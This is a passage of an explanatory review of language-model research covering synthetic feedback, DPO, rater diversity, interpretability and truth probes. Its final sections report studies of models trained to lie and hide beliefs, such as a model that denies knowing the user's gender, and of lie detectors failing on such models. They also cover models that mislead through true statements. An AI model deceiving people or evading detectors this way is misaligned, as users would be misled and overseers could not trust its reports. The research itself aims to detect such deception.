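The low toxicity figures may understate how toxic the outputs are. Deng and Raffel trained the reward model on comments from a dataset by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also develops Perspective, so the reward model and Perspective may miss the same toxic text. Perspective had caught very few of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. The method also works for other goals, and in a second experiment Deng and Raffel used it to make text either more positive or more negative in tone.

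### Training on synthetic feedback

Deng and Raffel's reward model still depended on human ratings. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, tried to do without most such ratings. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually writes better answers. They generated 10,000 queries and gave them to five set-ups of LLaMA, from a 30-billion-parameter model with their best prompt down to a 7-billion-parameter model with a single example. They then ranked the answers by which set-up produced them, without asking anyone to compare them.

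This rule is often wrong for an individual query, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They removed answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" and many pairs in which the supposedly better answer was short. They also trained a second reward model on data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and kept only the pairs that it ranked the same way. Stack Exchange data reflect users' votes, so this step introduced some human preferences.

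Kim and colleagues trained the main reward model on the remaining pairs, about 13,000 in all. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA then generated four answers at each turn of a simulated conversation, and the reward model selected the best. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 20,000 of these conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce the final model, ALMoST.

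They tested it on 221 pairs of answers, where the model had to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one, and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The figures are the percentage of correct choices made by models of about the same size.

| Model | Source of training data | Helpful, honest and harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2 | People | 52.0 | 24.2 |
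| Alpaca | InstructGPT | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| ALMoST | LLaMA | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 74.7 | 52.5 |

Dolly-v2 has a different base model, so the comparisons with Alpaca and Vicuna are better evidence about the training data. Human judges also compared the models' answers to 80 questions. ALMoST won 55.0% of the comparisons with Alpaca, but against Vicuna it won only 25% and tied another 25%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna more favourably than the human judges did. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so this fits Liu and colleagues' concern that graders may favour text like their own.

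Kim and colleagues also checked their reward model against a separate set of human choices. It agreed with 65.2% of them, compared with 71.8% for a reward model trained on the full human dataset. They describe this as 90% of the performance, which is generous because guessing gives 50% and always choosing the longer answer gives 59.4%. The model trained on synthetic feedback improved on the longer-answer rule by a little under half as much as the model trained on human data.

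ALMoST got worse at general knowledge and word prediction after reinforcement learning, a decline known as the alignment tax. Its honesty score also fell from 65.6% to 62.3%, a difference of only about two answers. Honesty in this test involves expressing uncertainty, so removing answers that said "I don't know" may have contributed to the drop.

Interest in feedback from models has continued. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls it a promising, scalable solution to the shortage of human data and adds that future models may need feedback beyond what people can provide.

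Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps the human choices but removes the separate reward model. Christopher Manning presented it in his keynote, though the paper, which he wrote with five colleagues, was not part of EMNLP. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective and rewrote the reward for an answer in terms of the model that would maximise it:

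reward = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability that this best model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the language model directly on people's choices, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual RLHF algorithm on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

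### Whose preferences models learn

DPO makes it easier to train on people's choices, but the result still depends on who those people are. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used feedback to steer large language models. Most relied on fewer than 100 people. In one Anthropic study, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in an OpenAI study, five people supplied half.

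The raters were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with master's degrees. But only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well, so it is hard to know how far this description fits the rest. Most studies gave raters no way to say that both answers were bad, which may be a particular problem when they judge harm.

Developers often aim for values that few people would reject, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kirk and colleagues argue that these are uncontroversial only because they are abstract. Two people can both want a harmless chatbot and still disagree about whether it should tell a particular joke. Several of the studies found low agreement between raters even when they had detailed guidelines.

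More diverse raters would make the feedback more representative but would not settle these disagreements. A model with millions of users still needs some shared standard, for example on which requests to refuse. Kirk and colleagues suggest drawing on existing law and human rights. Legal systems have long turned abstract values into decisions, and the researchers think it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect everyone. Law and human rights are a reasonable basis for rules on serious harm, but they are less useful for tone or political balance, which raters also judge and the law often barely covers. Laws also differ between countries.

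When feedback comes from models, the values come largely from whoever writes the instructions and examples. Kirk and colleagues found at least 13 papers in which the researchers did some of this work themselves, such as writing prompts or a list of principles for the model. Kim and colleagues report that their own method used 18 human annotations (10 sample queries and 8 example conversations). Feedback from models can therefore leave the choice of values to even fewer people than the small groups of raters that Kirk and colleagues criticised.

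## Experiments on what happens inside the models

FActScore and the reward models evaluate text that a language model has already written. Other researchers at EMNLP 2023 studied the computation that produces the text.

That computation runs through dozens of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the prompt, and each layer updates these vectors in two ways. Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so anything it uses from the rest of the prompt has to get there through attention. Researchers can therefore block attention between two tokens and see whether the prediction changes.

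### How examples in a prompt lead to an answer

In the best long paper, *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, which the general chair had described as poorly understood. Their prompts contained, for example, one film review labelled "Positive", another labelled "Negative" and a third for the model to label. They proposed that the label words act as anchors. In early layers, each label word gathers information from the example before it, and in late layers the last position in the prompt draws on the label words to choose an answer.

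They arrived at this idea by estimating how much each attention link matters. For each layer l, they calculated

I(l) = | Σₕ A(h,l) ⊙ ∂L/∂A(h,l) |

A(h,l) is the grid of attention weights in head h, one of several heads that work in parallel in layer l. L is the model's error on the task, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The result approximates how much the error would change if a weight fell to zero. With a single head, a weight of 0.2 scores 0.6 if the error changes at a rate of 3 per unit of weight. Links from example text to label words scored highly in early layers, while links from label words to the last position dominated in late layers.

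Wang and colleagues then tested the early stage in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They set the label words' attention to all earlier text to zero for five layers at a time and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. This had a marked effect in the first five layers but little effect in the last five. Isolating other words at random also had little effect. The tests covered four classification datasets: sentiment (SST-2), question types (TREC), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in dialogue (EmoC).

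The evidence for the late stage is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured how well the attention on each label word predicted the model's answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, late layers scored close to 0.8. This correlation doesn't show that the attention produces the answer.

They also built two methods on the idea. Re-weighting multiplies the attention from the last position to label i by e^(βᵢ), with βᵢ learned from four extra examples per class. The table gives GPT2-XL's accuracy in percent.

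| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example per class in the prompt | 61.3 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 51.9 |
| Five per class in the prompt (three for AGNews) | 64.8 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 46.9 |
| One per class, with re-weighting | 90.1 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 41.6 | 68.6 |

The gain is large, but GPT2-XL's initial accuracy of 15.4% was well below the 25% expected from random guessing among EmoC's four labels. Each β works as a fixed bonus or penalty for one label, so part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a bias towards certain labels.

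The other method speeds up the model by replacing the examples with saved vectors for the label words and for formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J ran 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6%. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell more, from 51.9% to 45.0%. As a control, Wang and colleagues saved the vectors of randomly chosen words instead. The best of 20 random sets gave GPT-J an accuracy of 52.3%, so the label words hold more of the useful information but not all of it.

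These results cover classification, where a single word can sum up each example. Many uses of in-context learning, such as imitating a writing style, have no label words. The models were also small and weak even for 2023, but Wang and colleagues repeated the main tests on LLaMA-33B, using "A" and "B" as labels for sentiment, and saw the same pattern.

Three years later, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) supplied the missing causal evidence for the late stage. They prompted three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They copied activations between pairs of prompts that differed in one place to see which activations carried the difference. In Qwen3-4B, copying one part of the label words' activations in layers 21 to 29 of 36 reproduced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels throughout the prompt.

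Gao and Gao give a more detailed account than the 2023 one. Each label word works like an entry in a lookup table, storing the class of the preceding sentence next to the label. About 20 attention heads write the class there, and about 90 heads in higher layers match it against the class of the new sentence and copy the label. The heads that write the class are mainly in the middle layers, so the anchor idea has held up better than the claim about the earliest layers. They studied only two-class labelling, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

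### How a model looks up a fact

Cutting attention can also help explain how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called their version attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It sets a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. They cut the links from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. Information blocked in one layer can still pass through another, so they cut the links in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

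Cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation before the subject.

Geva and colleagues next looked at what the subject's vector contains by the time the model uses it. They ran the vector through the model's output step to get a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. When they switched off the early MLPs in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention. The early MLPs therefore supply most of these associations, including ones that aren't needed to complete the sentence.

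Attention usually selects the word that completes the sentence. In 68.2% of GPT-2's test sentences, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked word in at least one layer's attention output. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it rather than just passing on the most prominent word. With the subject cut off, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

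Turning vectors into words is only an approximation, particularly in early layers. The experiments used only sentences that the model completed correctly, roughly 1,200 for each model, so they do not show what goes wrong when a model invents a fact.

Parts of the mechanism depend on the type of model. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied the method to Mamba, which does not use attention, and found that cutting off the subject consistently hurt predictions there too. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts, unlike the GPT models. Correcting a false fact by editing a model's weights may therefore require changing different parts of different models.

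### Reading truth from activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, without changing the model's computation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* was a Findings paper.

The researchers compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them false. They built most of the statements from tables, and made false versions of statements like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by taking the number from another row. They fed each statement to a model and recorded the activations at the statement's last token. They then trained a probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to tell true statements from false ones using those activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth,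 so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject.

At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. Accuracy varied a lot by topic, and for Llama 2 it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, reaching at most 64%. Its accuracy rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to adjust its threshold. GPT-4, which saw only the text, got 84%. The paper's title also goes further than the experiments, which gave the model no reason to lie. In the main test the model read other people's statements, and in this one it made ordinary mistakes.

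Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated versions of some of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". The table shows percent accuracy on the scientific facts.

| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
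|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated statements, so the word had some effect on these probes, but far too little. Even after extra training that included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

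Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no true or false labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p and q, the training minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The probes' training objective has two terms. The first pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the second pushes the lower probability towards 0. The probes met this objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

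Better training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. A probe could be tracking "true and commonly believed" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia", either of which would match the labels just as well as truth would. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, so they cannot rule out every such alternative. This matters most for the statements people would most want a lie detector to check.

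Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Following the philosopher Harding, they count a representation as belief-like only if it carries information about the truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

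A probe can only show that a piece of information is present in a model's activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention, such as Geva and colleagues' cuts, because only a change to the activations can show that the output depends on them. But a cut can put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use, so controls such as Wang and colleagues' random words are important.

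Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth could help a language model predict text, and that whether models track it is an empirical question. They do not conclude that models lack beliefs.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a main conference paper, examined why probes and a model's own answers sometimes disagree. Probes tend to be slightly more accurate, and some researchers had compared this gap to human deception. That comparison fits cases where the model confidently gives one answer and the probe confidently finds the other. Across several models and datasets, most disagreements arose when the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. In many cases the probes did better because their probabilities on uncertain questions were more realistic, not because they were confidently right more often. Sometimes the two did well on different questions, and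 combining them improved accuracy. Most of the gap looks like ordinary error and gives little reason to think that the models were hiding what they knew.

### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) surveyed nearly 70 works that connect the study of model internals with safety. Much of the newer evidence on truth probes supports Levinstein and Herrmann. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reused Azaria and Mitchell's probe on reworked statements and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concluded that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. If so, a probe may miss a false answer that a model builds from real associations with a familiar subject.

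Researchers have also begun to combine probes with interventions. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked attention to the key words of a question and checked whether a probe's prediction about the answer changed. The predictions fell into two distinct groups, those that depended on the question and those that did not, which suggests that models encode truthfulness in two ways. Blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect. The experiment shows where the probe's signal comes from, but not whether the model uses that signal.

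In a larger change, researchers now test probes on models that have been made to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute defined a lie in *Did you lie?* as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model treated its user as a woman, choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked.

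Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of a model's answers, and a language model that read the reasoning. Across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, all four tended to work better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of the probes and the classifier, which averages the scores on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

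Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and fixing it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. They think detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that current ones cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

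Probes can also fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers by the same character. Recognising a prompt that encourages falsehood doesn't help a probe with this task, because both answers follow the same prompt.

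A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models do this reliably. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag these answers, because every statement is true.
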